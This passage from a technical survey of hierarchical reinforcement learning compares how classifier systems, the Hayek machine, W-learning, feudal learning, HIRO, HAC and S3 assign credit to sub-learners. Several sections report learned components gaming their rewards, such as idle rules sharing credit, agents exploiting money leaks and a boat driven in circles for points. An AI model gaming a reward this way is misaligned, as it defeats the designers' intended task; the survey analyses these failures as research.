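Holland considered whether a rule could collect bids without doing any work. Suppose a rule D posts the same message as B but leaves the gripper open. C also checks the sensors and stays inactive because the gripper is open, so D loses its bid and earns nothing. Each attempt takes a tenth of D's remaining strength. After twenty attempts it has about 12 per cent left, and stronger rules outbid it.

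This defence depends on D acting alone. Holland mentioned that two such rules might become active together and called that case more interesting, but did not pursue it. If B and D are active together, B closes the gripper, both rules' messages satisfy C, and each rule receives 10 of C's bid of 20. Both settle at a strength of 100, although D does not help close the gripper.

B's lower strength can then lead the robot to do a less valuable job. Suppose a rule E would use the gripper for such a job and bids 15. When two rules would set the same motor differently, the higher bidder usually controls it. B would have won with a bid of 20, but it now bids 10, so the robot does E's job. D then earns nothing from C and gradually loses strength. B doesn't recover unless the system sometimes lets a lower bidder act, because a rule earns nothing if it never wins.

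Step 4 gives rules an easier way to earn credit. If a rule F happens to be active when the box leaves the floor, F and C each receive 10 of the 20. C, B and A then each settle at a strength of 100 instead of 200. F loses its bid each time it becomes active, which limits its gains. If it is active five times for every reward, it settles at a strength of 20, where five bids of 2 equal its income of 10. Because bids shrink along with strength, a rule with any regular income never falls to zero.

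Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a tragedy of the commons in which a rule can profit by being active at the right moment, even if its action makes the system perform worse. They add that classifier systems rarely sustain chains of more than a few rules. They were promoting a rival design, but they base the claim about chains on an earlier review by Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg.

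Holland had a good use for shared rewards, though. In his example, a general "going home" rule stays active through a whole journey while other rules find the car and run the errands. Because it is still active at the end, it gets a share of the reward. The next time the rule that started the journey acts, the "going home" rule passes some of that share back to it. Credit therefore reaches the start of a long plan on the next run instead of moving back one rule at a time. However, sharing the reward among active rules doesn't distinguish this helpful rule from the idle rule F, since both are active when the reward arrives.

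In the bucket brigade, a rule gives up some of its strength to be chosen and gains strength only if other rules use its message or a reward arrives, so there is no proposal reward of the kind in the box example. However, a rule that changed nothing can still gain strength this way. Each rule also has only one strength. If a gripping rule's messages are used mostly by floor-clearing rules, its strength reflects their bids, and it makes the same bid when the next job is to load a shelf. The designer can separate the two cases by writing the current job into the rules' conditions, but the system must then learn each version separately.

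### Auctions in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine kept Holland's idea of rules that pay one another but changed who owns the reward. Baum claimed in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) that prices in such a system come to estimate future reward, and that a new agent can enter only if it has greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, an agent is a short computer program with a stored amount of wealth. The agents act one at a time, and an auction decides which acts next. Before each auction, every agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if the estimate exceeds its wealth. The top bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction, then carries out its own actions. It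 collects any reward from the world and the winning bid from the next auction.

Baum and Durdanovic report the bids for one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a marked one. Four agents took part, and the last won twice. The gains below are calculated from these bids, before tax and other deductions.

| Auction | Winning agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
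|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | a1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | a1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | a1198 | 13.74 | 13.85, from itself | 0.11 |
| 5 | a1198 | 13.85 | 13, from the puzzle | −0.85 |

The gains add up to 6.25, which is the reward of 13 minus the 6.75 that the first agent paid in. Money is conserved because whatever one agent pays, another receives. The agents as a group can therefore get richer only by earning more from the world. The system also enforces property rights, which means only the current owner can act on the world, sell it or collect its reward. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

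An idle agent like F cannot profit here. If it buys the world for 10 and changes nothing, it can resell it for at most 10, because any agent willing to pay more would have outbid F in the earlier auction. F also loses a little to the tax that every agent pays for computing time. H59's trick would fail too, because reward goes to the owner and there is no list of contributors to join.

Wealthy agents create new ones by copying themselves with mutations. The creator gives its offspring starting capital and then takes a share of the offspring's profits, typically a tenth. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns what is left to its creator.

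In one variant, Baum and Durdanovic let special agents write new agents. Each new agent paid its writer a tenth of any profit plus a small fixed sum. Unlike H59, which gained its score from being listed as a discoverer, a writer earned little unless its creations made money, and it lost money when one of them used up part of its starting capital. After a week, the variant performed 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that threw away the writers' work and used mutated agents instead. However, the extra computation was slow, and the variant did no better than the simpler system without writers.

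### Results in Blocks World

Blocks World was the main test. It has four stacks of coloured blocks, and the first is a model that the learner must not touch. The learner moves one block at a time among the other three until the second stack matches the model, and then it must declare that it is done. The reward comes only at the end and equals the height of the model stack. The learner earns nothing if its declaration is wrong or it makes too many moves.

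In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents a ready-made function, NumCorrect, that counts the correct blocks from the bottom up. With it, the agents solved problems with 100-block models almost every time. The hardest test used three colours and models 200 blocks high.

| Method | NumCorrect supplied | Height of model stack solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine, best run | yes | 200, almost 90% of the time |
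| Hayek machine | no | about 50 |
| Hayek machine, winner drawn at random in proportion to bids | yes | never more than 6 |
| Neural network, easier version | yes | about 8 |
| Neural network, easier version | no | 4 |

An outside signal told the networks when the stack was complete, which made their version easier, so the comparison favours them. NumCorrect made a large difference to the Hayek machine because it supplies much of what an agent needs to judge progress. When Baum and Durdanovic left it out but added an instruction that picks at random between two pieces of code, the agents consistently discovered the exact function themselves. Those runs were perhaps a hundred times slower, and after a week the system reliably solved only 20-block problems.

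In the winning strategy, a few agents cleared wrong blocks off the second stack, about a thousand others each tried a different way of adding correct blocks, and a third group declared the job done. The agents' bids rose roughly in proportion to NumCorrect, so the agent that made the most progress usually won the bidding. This kept the payments working even though hundreds of agents could act in sequence before any reward arrived.

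Results on other puzzles were more modest. On the Rubik's cube, progress levelled off after a few days, with about half the cube solved. The best Rush Hour run solved nine of the forty puzzles, and all the runs together solved fifteen. A rival method, which evolved whole programs with the same instructions, solved none.

### When the system creates money

Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their own rule of property rights in some runs by drawing the winner at random in proportion to the bids, as some classifier researchers had recommended. The owner could then no longer be sure of keeping the world by outbidding everyone. Those runs never got past six blocks.

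Breaking conservation of money had an effect closer to the box example. Baum had tried giving new agents money from outside the economy, and bugs in the code had created money more than once. Baum and Durdanovic report that each time, the system immediately learned to exploit the new source, and the agents stopped cooperating on the problems. They give no figures for these runs but describe the same pattern for several different leaks. Too high a tax drained money away, and the economy collapsed into more or less random agents.

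P1's proposal reward is money of this kind, because it adds 1 to the sub-learner's reward without taking anything from P1 or requiring anything from the world. If P1 had to pay for each push out of its own wealth, it would soon run out unless the pushes earned the money back. Conservation would therefore stop pointless payments, but not payments by a P1 that gains from having a box against the wall.

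The Rush Hour example shows a mild form of the averaging that harms P2. The last agent bid 13.85 for a final position worth 13, and so lost on that puzzle overall. Baum and Durdanovic note that it was profitable on other puzzles, so those profits covered the loss. The agents compute their bids from the position, so they can bid differently in different puzzles, and a more accurate rival could eventually replace an agent that overbids. But an agent's wealth is a single total, so a rich agent can keep making a costly mistake in a situation that rarely comes up.

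*Economy of Minds* extends the Hayek machine to agents that share one language model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a bid, wealth, and a condition that determines when it may bid. The highest eligible bidder takes control. Each agent's bid is a single number that doesn't depend on the current state, so the condition has to keep the agent out of situations where the bid would be too high.

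### W-learning

In the systems above, a component's bid depends on its expected gain from acting. In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), the bid depends on what a component loses when another one acts. The method is designed for a robot with several goals at once, such as finding food and hiding from predators. Each goal has its own Q-learning agent with its own reward. In every state, each agent suggests an action with a weight $W$, and the robot carries out the suggestion with the largest weight.

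In one of his illustrations, a Hide agent always suggests going to the nest, with a weight of 9. A Food agent suggests going to the food, with a weight of 10 when the robot is carrying nothing and 5 when it is carrying food. The robot fetches food and takes it to the nest, although neither agent has that goal or any explicit knowledge of the other.

The weights come from the Q-values that each agent has already learned. Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, points out that these numbers contain more than a ranking of actions, because they also indicate how much an agent will suffer if the robot ignores it. His doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1997), turns this into an update rule. Suppose the robot is in state $x$ and obeys some other agent, which leads to state $y$. Agent $i$, which suggested $a_i$, then updates its weight:

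$$W_i(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(x) + \alpha\,\Bigl[\,Q_i(x,a_i) - \bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(y,b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the return that agent $i$ expected from its own suggestion. The rest is the return it got instead, which is its own reward $r_i$ plus the discounted value, for its own goal, of the state where the robot ended up. The difference is the agent's loss when the robot does not follow its suggestion.

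For example, suppose the robot takes Hide's action because Hide has a weight of 3 and Food has a weight of 0. Food's own action had an estimated value of 10. Instead, Food receives no reward, and its best action in the new state has a value of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is worth 4.5, so Food's loss is 5.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Food's weight rises to 2.75, and then to about 4.13 after the same loss a second time. This exceeds Hide's weight, so the robot now takes Food's action. If Hide's loss is only 1 each time the robot goes for food, its weight falls from 3 towards 1, and Food stays in control of that state.

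The agent in control doesn't update its weight. If it did, the rule would pull the weight down toward zero, because on average the agent gets what it expected. Another agent would then take over, and control would pass back and forth forever. An agent's bid can therefore rise only through losses it suffers when the robot does something other than what the agent proposed, whereas a proposal reward would raise the bid when the proposal was accepted.

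Under this arrangement, an agent can take control after a single unlucky experience that exaggerates its usual loss. It then keeps the inflated weight because it stops updating that weight once in control. Humphrys addresses this by choosing winners partly at random at first, so that every agent samples its losses several times before the competition settles.

W-learning also keeps weights separate from skills. An agent's Q-values record how to pursue its goal and its weights record how hard to compete for control, so it can relearn its weights when its rivals change without changing its Q-values. But each agent serves one goal with one reward, so there is no shared sub-learner for a second parent to call. A similar problem still arises when an agent cannot observe everything that matters and two situations look identical to it. It stores one weight for both, an average of its losses in each,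 so it may win control where it has little at stake and lose it where it has a lot, much as P2 gets an action chosen for P1.

In *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys describes an alternative, Long-Ji Lin's hierarchical Q-learning, in which the agents suggest actions and a controlling Q-learner learns which agent to obey in each state. The controller can learn from a reward for the whole task, but somebody has to write that reward, and Humphrys considered the intermediate rewards hard to design. W-learning avoids that by using only the agents' own rewards, so the sizes of those rewards determine which agent wins. Doubling every reward that an agent receives doubles its expected losses and therefore its bids.

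For the same reason, W-learning cannot protect against a false reward that has already entered the Q-values. Suppose an agent's only suggestion is to push the box to the wall and grip it. This is worth 0.2 by the subgoal's test, but P1 adds 1 whenever the robot does it, so the agent learns a value of 1.2. If the robot obeys another agent and the first agent gets nothing, the first agent records a loss of 1.2 instead of 0.2, and its bid settles at six times the correct level.

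## Managers and workers in feudal learning

W-learning takes each agent's rewards as its designer wrote them, so it cannot remove a false one. Feudal reinforcement learning instead restricts what a learner can be rewarded for. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) models the method on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the managers below it and decides their rewards, and only the lowest level acts on the world. A manager in the middle is rewarded by the one above, so it loses reward if its commands don't serve the task it was given.

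In feudal learning, a manager is the learner for a parent goal, and the manager below it is a sub-learner. A command sets the sub-learner's subgoal. In later systems with only two levels, the lower learner is called a worker.

A command is at first an arbitrary symbol. The sub-manager's state includes the command and the agent's location, so the sub-manager stores a separate value for each action under each command. "South" comes to mean something once the sub-manager has learned which actions earn reward under that command.

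### Reward hiding and information hiding

Reward hiding means that a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out the manager's command, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. The sub-manager gets the reward for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal turns out to be useless, and gets nothing if it misses the subgoal, even if its actions happen to complete the manager's task.

Information hiding limits what each level observes. A manager sees the world only in the detail its own choices require. Its sub-managers don't see the task it is working on, and the manager above doesn't see which commands it issued. A manager still needs a test of whether each command succeeded and some measure of the cost of carrying it out. Hiding everything else leaves each level with fewer situations to learn about.

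### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze on a square grid. They divided the grid into quarters, then divided each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares. An eight-by-eight grid gives four quarters, sixteen blocks and sixty-four squares. Managers at each level take charge of separate regions.

A manager can command a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal inside the current region. The top manager can only command a search, and the lowest level can only move. A manager gets control back when the agent enters a different region at that manager's level. The system also needs a time limit, because a sub-manager could otherwise search forever in a region that doesn't contain the goal.

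A manager updates its values only if the levels below carried out their orders. Suppose it commands a move south, but the agent moves east and happens to reach the goal. The manager doesn't learn from this success, so it doesn't wrongly raise the value of "South". Dayan and Hinton write that managers should learn only from the "honest labour" of their sub-managers.

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary Q-learning on a 32-by-32 maze, measuring the average number of steps to the goal from all the test locations. They then moved the goal and let both systems learn again. On the first goal, the feudal system started more slowly because many of its low-level actions served no command and it had to learn not to order impossible moves. After that, it learned much faster than Q-learning. The pattern was similar for the second goal. The feudal system was slow to stop searching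 the old location, but explored efficiently once it did.

In mazes of other sizes, the feudal system made up for its slow start in fewer iterations as the task became more complex. The learning curves come from one kind of maze, and Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning settings, so they are better evidence for this pattern than for the size of the gap.

The feudal system's later speed came from skills that didn't depend on where the goal was. It had learned moves that the current goal didn't require, such as going east from one quarter to the next, and could use them when the goal moved, whereas ordinary Q-learning had learned only how to reach one target. However, each sub-manager learned to obey every command it might receive, including useless ones, which Dayan and Hinton admitted could be very inefficient. The division into regions also caused some detours, such as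 the trained agent going north from one square when going south would have been better.

The experiment tested reuse across goals, but not reuse by several managers. Each sub-manager had exactly one manager above it, so no second manager could inherit a false value.

### Commands that name states and commands that name actions

With a second manager, reward hiding would still prevent the false value in the box example, as long as commands specify states. If both managers command "hold the box", the worker receives a reward of 1 if the gripper ends up holding the box and 0 otherwise, whichever manager gave the command. The manager whose goal is a clear floor cannot add a reward for pushing the box to the wall, because the command specifies only holding the box. The stored value of the push therefore stays at its true utility, however often that manager gives the command.

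That manager can still get a clear floor by issuing a different command, "box against the wall", whose values the worker stores separately. Ten managers that all command "hold the box" train one shared skill, which the worker would have to relearn for each manager if it kept separate values for each. The drawback is that each manager has to express its goal as a state. A pass-or-fail command cannot express a weighted preference, such as one for the grip with some weight on a clear floor, so the manager has to issue two commands in turn or give up one of its goals.

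The protection weakens if the command is itself an action. Suppose a manager commands "push the box to the wall, then grip it". A worker that attempts this earns a reward of 1 for obeying, even though the grip fails four times in five. Because the reward depends on the proposed action and not on its result, the stored value of 1 measures only obedience.

The harm depends on how the worker and manager use the number. If the worker stores one value per action and ignores the command, the original failure returns in full. If it stores values by command, a manager that commands "hold the box" is safe unless it chooses between commands by comparing the worker's values. In that case, it would prefer the push, valued at 1, to an ordinary grip, valued at 0.9. Dayan and Hinton's managers don't make this comparison. Each manager keeps its own values for its commands and updates them from its own reward,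 so it would learn that the push rarely produces a box.

The commands in the maze are named after actions, such as "South", but a sub-manager earns its reward only when the agent reaches the right state. For "South", the agent must enter the region to the south, and heading south into a barrier earns nothing.

### Obeying a mistaken command

A worker trained this way carries out a foolish command as competently as a sensible one. If a manager sends the agent to the wrong quarter of the maze, the sub-managers take it there efficiently and collect their rewards. They can't correct the mistake because information hiding conceals the larger task from them.

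Dayan and Hinton accepted this because managers make many mistakes early in learning. If sub-managers earned reward only when the whole system succeeded, they would learn almost nothing until the agent found the goal by luck. Reward hiding, which applies Minsky's idea of local reward at every level, means they can become good at moving between regions before the system has ever reached its main goal. If a command is useless, the manager that gave it earns nothing from its own manager, but the sub-manager that carried it out is still rewarded.

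Dayan and Hinton conceded that a sub-manager could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it could see the larger task. But if every sub-manager saw the whole task, each would face a problem as large as the original, and the hierarchy would have no purpose.

This is a good argument as long as managers learn from their mistakes, but it doesn't help if the top manager's own reward is faulty. In CoastRunners, a feudal agent could have workers with perfectly accurate values for steering and still drive the boat in circles, because its top manager would earn points for ordering them to do so.

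### FeUdal Networks let the worker see the score

Recent papers mostly use the deep-learning successors from 2017 and 2018 as baselines. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) replaced the many managers of the maze with two neural networks, a manager and a worker. The manager learns its own summary of the situation, a list of numbers $s_t$, and sets a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in which that summary should change. The worker chooses the moves in a video game.

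The worker earns an intrinsic reward for moving in the commanded direction:

$$r^I_t = \frac{\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \dots + \cos\theta_c}{c}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the goal issued $k$ steps ago and the change in the summary since then. Its cosine is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the goal points east and the state has moved three units east and four north, the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. The formula averages the cosine over the last $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments. The reward depends on how the summary changed, so an action that changes nothing relevant earns no reward.

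However, the worker also receives the game's own reward. It maximises

$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t$$

where $R_t$ is the return from the game, $R^I_t$ is the return from following goals, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of obedience. Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledged that Dayan and Hinton had wanted to conceal the environment's reward completely from the lower levels, and called their own approach "softer". Their reason was practical. They also trained a purely feudal version, whose worker earned only the intrinsic reward. It did better than the other altered versions in that comparison but worse than the full system, and they concluded that the worker benefits from experiencing the external reward. The best value of $\alpha$ varied. On two of the games, Gravitar and Amidar, higher scores went with a high $\alpha$, while on others the best setting could be lower.

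Adding the game's points to the worker's reward can lead it away from the manager's goal. Suppose following the goal earns an intrinsic return of 1 and no points, while turning aside earns an intrinsic return of 0.2 and one point. If $\alpha$ is the weight on intrinsic return, following the goal is worth $\alpha$ and turning aside is worth $1 + 0.2\alpha$, so the worker turns aside whenever $\alpha$ is below 1.25. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew $\alpha$ from between 0 and 1, so this worker would always turn aside. In a single game, that could be the right choice, because the point counts toward the score and the manager may have overlooked it. But the worker's learned values now include that game's points, so it would still turn aside if a second manager issued the same goal in a game without them.

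This would be value contamination without any proposal reward. The experiments measured the benefit of the extra reward but not this contamination, since they didn't pass a worker to a manager with a different task. In the closest test, a trained agent played the same games with the same scoring, but chose an action at every step instead of every fourth step. It learned faster than an agent that started from scratch.

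The full system did well on games that require long-term planning. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it solved the first room in fewer than 200 million observations, while a standard recurrent network needed more than 300 million. It later scored up to 2,600 points. The standard network did better on Alien, and also on Seaquest and Breakout, where long-term planning seemed to matter less.

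The manager learns only from the game's reward. Klissarov and colleagues write its update as the manager's advantage multiplied by the change that would bring the goal closer to the direction the state actually moved. When the return is higher than expected, the update turns the goal towards where the worker went, even if the manager had set a different goal. Dayan and Hinton's managers would have discarded experience in which the worker didn't follow the goal it was given.

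Some later work kept the softer rule. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which arranges managers and workers as a graph, adds the environment's reward to the intrinsic reward at each level. It also keeps the intrinsic reward between 0 and 2, so that lower levels never lose reward for ignoring commands early in training.

### HIRO and the problem of old commands

HIRO went back to strict reward hiding. Its upper level collects the environment's reward, and its lower level earns only

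$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

which is minus the distance between the state it was told to reach and the state it has reached. If the command is to move three metres east and four north, and the robot first moves three metres east, it is still four metres short and earns −4. HIRO then changes the goal to "four metres north", so the target stays in the same place as the robot moves.

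*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* expresses goals as raw observations of the robot, such as the positions of its body and limbs, rather than as a summary that the manager has to learn first. The worker therefore gets useful feedback from its first step, even if the manager's goals are still poor. This design applies Dayan and Hinton's argument for obedience.

The three main tests used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In Ant Maze, it walks round a bent corridor. In Ant Push, it pushes a block aside without jamming it in the passage, and in Ant Fall, it pushes a block into a gap to make a bridge. The best policies HIRO learned within 10 million steps succeeded 99, 92 and 66 per cent of the time. A version that rewarded direction, as FeUdal Networks do, succeeded 16, 6 and 7 per cent of the time, and one with learned goal representations scored zero on all three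 tests. The HIRO researchers rebuilt these alternatives from their published description because the official code was not available, and they left out one component, so the comparison is not a direct test of the original system.

HIRO also reuses old experience, which reduces how much new experience it needs but creates a problem for the manager. Suppose an untrained worker received the command "five metres east" and moved only two. From the stored record, the manager learns that this command moves the robot two metres. After another month of training, the same command might move the robot the full five metres, so the record would no longer be accurate.

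HIRO therefore relabels old commands. It keeps the worker's actions and replaces the command with one that would lead today's worker to take those same actions, which here might be "two metres east". For each record, it considers ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that the worker actually achieved, and eight random goals centred on that change. It picks the candidate $\tilde g$ that minimises

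$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ are the old actions and $\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ are the actions that the current worker would choose under the candidate goal.

Without this correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. The researchers also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the problem because the worker no longer changes. This helped on a simpler apple-gathering task but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to keep learning as the robot reached new places. They took the gain on the apple task as a sign that the correction was still imperfect.

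Relabelling protects the manager from outdated information about its worker. It doesn't change the worker's reward, so it wouldn't remove a false value introduced by a badly designed reward. HIRO avoids such a value by basing the worker's reward on distance.

### Subgoals that no worker can reach

A manager can also learn to propose subgoals that are useless or out of reach. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* addresses this risk with a method called Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). In HAC, managers issue target states, and each level has at most $H$ attempts to reach a target before the level above takes over.

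Like HIRO, HAC rewrites the manager's records, but it uses the hindsight method described earlier, which treats the state the worker reached as the one the manager proposed. In such a record, called a hindsight action transition, the manager's reward is 0 if that state meets the overall goal and −1 if it doesn't.

Such a record stays valid as long as the environment doesn't change, because any worker that can reach its assigned subgoal would produce the same one. HIRO's manager learns what its current worker will do with a subgoal, whereas HAC's manager learns what a perfect worker would do. The HAC researchers argued that HIRO's manager may be unable to learn much until its worker's behavior stabilizes, while HAC can train all its levels at once.

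A second kind of rewriting deals with sparse rewards. A robot that never reaches its goal receives only rewards of −1. HAC therefore copies its records and replaces the goal in the copies with a state the robot did reach, so that at least one record contains a success. These hindsight goal transitions help both the manager and the worker.

Together, these two methods give the manager records of only the subgoals that the worker reached within $H$ steps. A target on the far side of the maze never appears in them, so the manager's neural network has to estimate its value without data, and the estimate can be high. When the researchers trained three-level agents without any records of such targets, the managers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. The researchers found that the stored values of those subgoals were high.

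Among the feudal systems, this is the closest documented case to a proposal whose high value isn't based on any achievement. The cause was different, though, because no parent had rewarded the distant subgoals. The researchers thought the values were probably high because the manager had no evidence against them.

HAC fills the gap with subgoal testing, the penalty for missed subgoals mentioned earlier. In the experiments, the manager tested 30 per cent of its proposals, and the penalty was $-H$. During a test, the worker must follow its learned policy exactly, without the random variation it normally adds to explore.

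The effect depends on how far away the subgoal is. If even a perfect worker couldn't reach it in $H$ steps, its only records are penalties, and its value falls to $-H$. If the current worker can already reach it, testing changes little. Suppose instead that a better-trained worker could reach it, but the current one can't. If hindsight records put its value at −2, the penalty is −5, and one record in ten is a penalty, the value settles at $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-5) = -2.3$. The manager becomes slightly less likely to propose the subgoal but still can, which gives the worker a chance to improve.

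In the box example, whoever set a penalty for failed grips had to know the largest reward any parent would give. HAC avoids this problem because its rewards are never positive and its networks keep every value between $-H$ and 0. A subgoal that fails every test therefore gets the lowest value allowed, $-H$.

Penalties can also make a manager too cautious. In another version, the researchers penalised every missed subgoal, including those the worker missed because of its own random exploration. Distant subgoals were penalised most, since noise had more time to throw the robot off course. This version did significantly worse. The researchers thought its managers had learned to set subgoals too close to the robot, which led to long sequences that took longer to learn.

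### HIRO and HAC compared

HAC and HIRO have each outperformed the other in different tests. The HAC researchers compared a two-level HAC with HIRO on three simulated tasks (balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and moving an ant to a target). HAC did significantly better on all three, but the researchers reported the results only as charts. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) gives numerical success rates for two mazes, where HIRO's were higher than HAC's.

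| Maze | HAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 82% ± 16 | 91% ± 2 |
| Complex | 0% ± 0 | 68% ± 8 |

On the simple maze, the difference is small compared with the variation in HAC's results. On the complex maze, HAC failed completely. Christen and colleagues point out that HIRO rewards any progress towards a goal, while HAC gives no credit for a near miss, and this difference might be one reason for the failure. They were promoting their own system, HiDe, but it also uses HAC's hindsight methods and subgoal testing, so they evidently didn't blame those parts.

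In a narrower experiment, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared only different kinds of relabelling in Ant Maze, averaging over five runs. HIRO's relabelling did better than HAC's, and agents learned faster with either than with no relabelling. This favours HIRO's method on that task, but it is not evidence about three-level hierarchies, which HAC supports and HIRO does not.

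Christen and colleagues also tested the agents, without retraining, on reversed, flipped or rotated versions of both mazes. HAC and HIRO scored zero on all of them. Their workers earned reward only for reaching commanded states, so no proposal reward could have caused these failures. Christen and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation to the upper level, which learns its values for one environment.

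HiDe uses a strict form of information hiding in which only the planner sees the map and only the controller sees the state of the robot's joints. This let Christen and colleagues train a planner with a simple rolling ball and then attach it to a humanoid body, or to a robot arm that pushed a cube around obstacles. Even when the worker's value estimates are accurate, reuse also depends on whether the manager's knowledge fits the new task.

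### Workers that obey too quickly

HAC's worker receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its subgoal, so it learns to get there as fast as it can. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) showed that this causes problems when other objects in the environment are moving. In one of the paper's tasks, a sailing ship has to pass under a drawbridge just after it opens. The ship cannot brake, so the best plan is to wait before unfurling the sails. HAC's manager can specify a position but not an arrival time, so once the worker had learned to move fast, the manager could no longer make it wait.

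In another task, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment so that it can use the platform later. HAC's success rate levelled off at about 40 per cent. In some runs, the agent learned the task and then lost the ability as the worker got faster, because the manager's sequence of subgoals no longer took the right amount of time. Gürtler and colleagues added a time to each subgoal and rewarded their worker only if it was at the subgoal at that moment. This raised the success rate to about 86 per cent.

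The worker obeyed the manager's commands throughout, but the commands left out the timing the manager needed, and the worker chose it badly because it was rewarded for speed. Each level of such a hierarchy can do its own task as well as possible while the whole system performs far worse than it could. Adding the time to the commands let the manager specify what it needed without giving the worker any of the manager's reward.

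Gürtler and colleagues also identified a drawback of subgoal testing. A hindsight record describes a perfect worker, but a penalty reflects the worker's ability at the time of the test. If the worker improves, the penalty becomes outdated, which is the problem hindsight was meant to solve. They still kept the tests in their method, because without them the manager would not account for what its worker could do.

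### Predictable subgoals and shared rewards

Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, argue that relabelling addresses only the symptoms of a changing worker, and that the manager should prefer subgoals whose outcome it can predict. For example, if a robot might fail to squeeze through a narrow doorway but will almost certainly reach a nearby junction, the manager should favour the junction, even though both are within reach.

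Their system trains a neural network to predict the range of states in which the worker might end up after each command. The more widely those states spread, the lower the command's potential:

$$\Phi(s,g) = -\beta \times \text{(total variance of the predicted landing states)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The manager's extra reward is the change in potential from one command to the next, $\gamma\Phi_{\text{next}} - \Phi_{\text{now}}$.

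Like a proposal reward, this reward depends on a forecast about the command and not on what the worker then achieves. It should be safe because the rewards cancel over time. Ignoring the discount, if the potential goes from 0 to −3, then to −1 and back to 0, the manager receives −3, +2 and +1, which sum to zero. The manager gets earlier guidance about risky commands but gains nothing overall by collecting safe ones. If it instead received a plain bonus for each predictable subgoal, it could collect that bonus indefinitely by telling the robot to stay where it was. The proof that rewards of this kind leave the best policy unchanged requires the discount factor, which appears in the paper's formula but not in its printed algorithm, so the guarantee may be only approximate in practice.

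Srivastava and Jerath also checked whether the manager set subgoals that were too easy. In Ant Push, the predicted landing states moved closer to the subgoals during training and away from the area where a push would jam the block. The worker was making progress rather than predictably standing still.

They tested S3 against HIRO and against HRAC, a method that restricts the manager to subgoals within a set number of steps. Each method had five runs of 5 million steps. The last column gives the results from HIRO's own paper for its best policy within 10 million steps.

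| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC | HIRO in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 83% | 79% | 83% | 99% |
| Ant Push | 19% | 13% | 18% | 92% |
| Ant Fall | 37% | 6% | 0% | 66% |

S3 has a clear lead only on Ant Fall, where a small error can drop the block or the robot into the gap. On Ant Push, the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the results. HIRO's scores in this comparison are also far below those in its original paper, which S3 doesn't match on any task. Shorter training and different scoring could explain some of this, but the comparison is weak evidence that S3 improves on HIRO at its best. The Ant Fall result is better evidence for the narrower claim that predictability matters most where mistakes are irreversible.

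In *SCOPE* (2025), a planning method for text environments, the manager first learns to reproduce ready-made sequences of subgoals. It then practises by proposing subgoals to a world model, which first checks whether each one is achievable within a set number of steps, and the manager learns from the attempts that succeed. HAC instead tests whether a subgoal is reachable by having a worker attempt it. A model can do this with fewer resources, but if it wrongly classifies a subgoal as achievable, the manager could learn to propose that subgoal because of a success that occurs only in the model.

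Another recent method rejects reward hiding altogether. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a worker's reward is the advantage of the manager above it. If the manager issues a goal that lasts $k$ steps, the worker's reward during those steps is based on

$$r + \gamma V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before})$$

where $r$ is the manager's reward for the period and $V$ is the manager's estimate of how good its situation is. The paper proves, with an approximation along the way, that workers that maximise this reward also maximise the objective of the whole system.

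That answers the objection about mistaken commands, because a worker gains little from a goal that leaves its manager no better off. But it also gives up the advantage Dayan and Hinton wanted from obedience, which was that a worker in the maze could learn to go south before any manager knew where the goal was. Early in training, $V$ is mostly guesswork, so the manager's errors distort what the worker learns. The proof also covers hierarchies in which a worker's manager changes over time, but all those managers serve one global objective.

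## Separate values for the subtask and its parents in MAXQ

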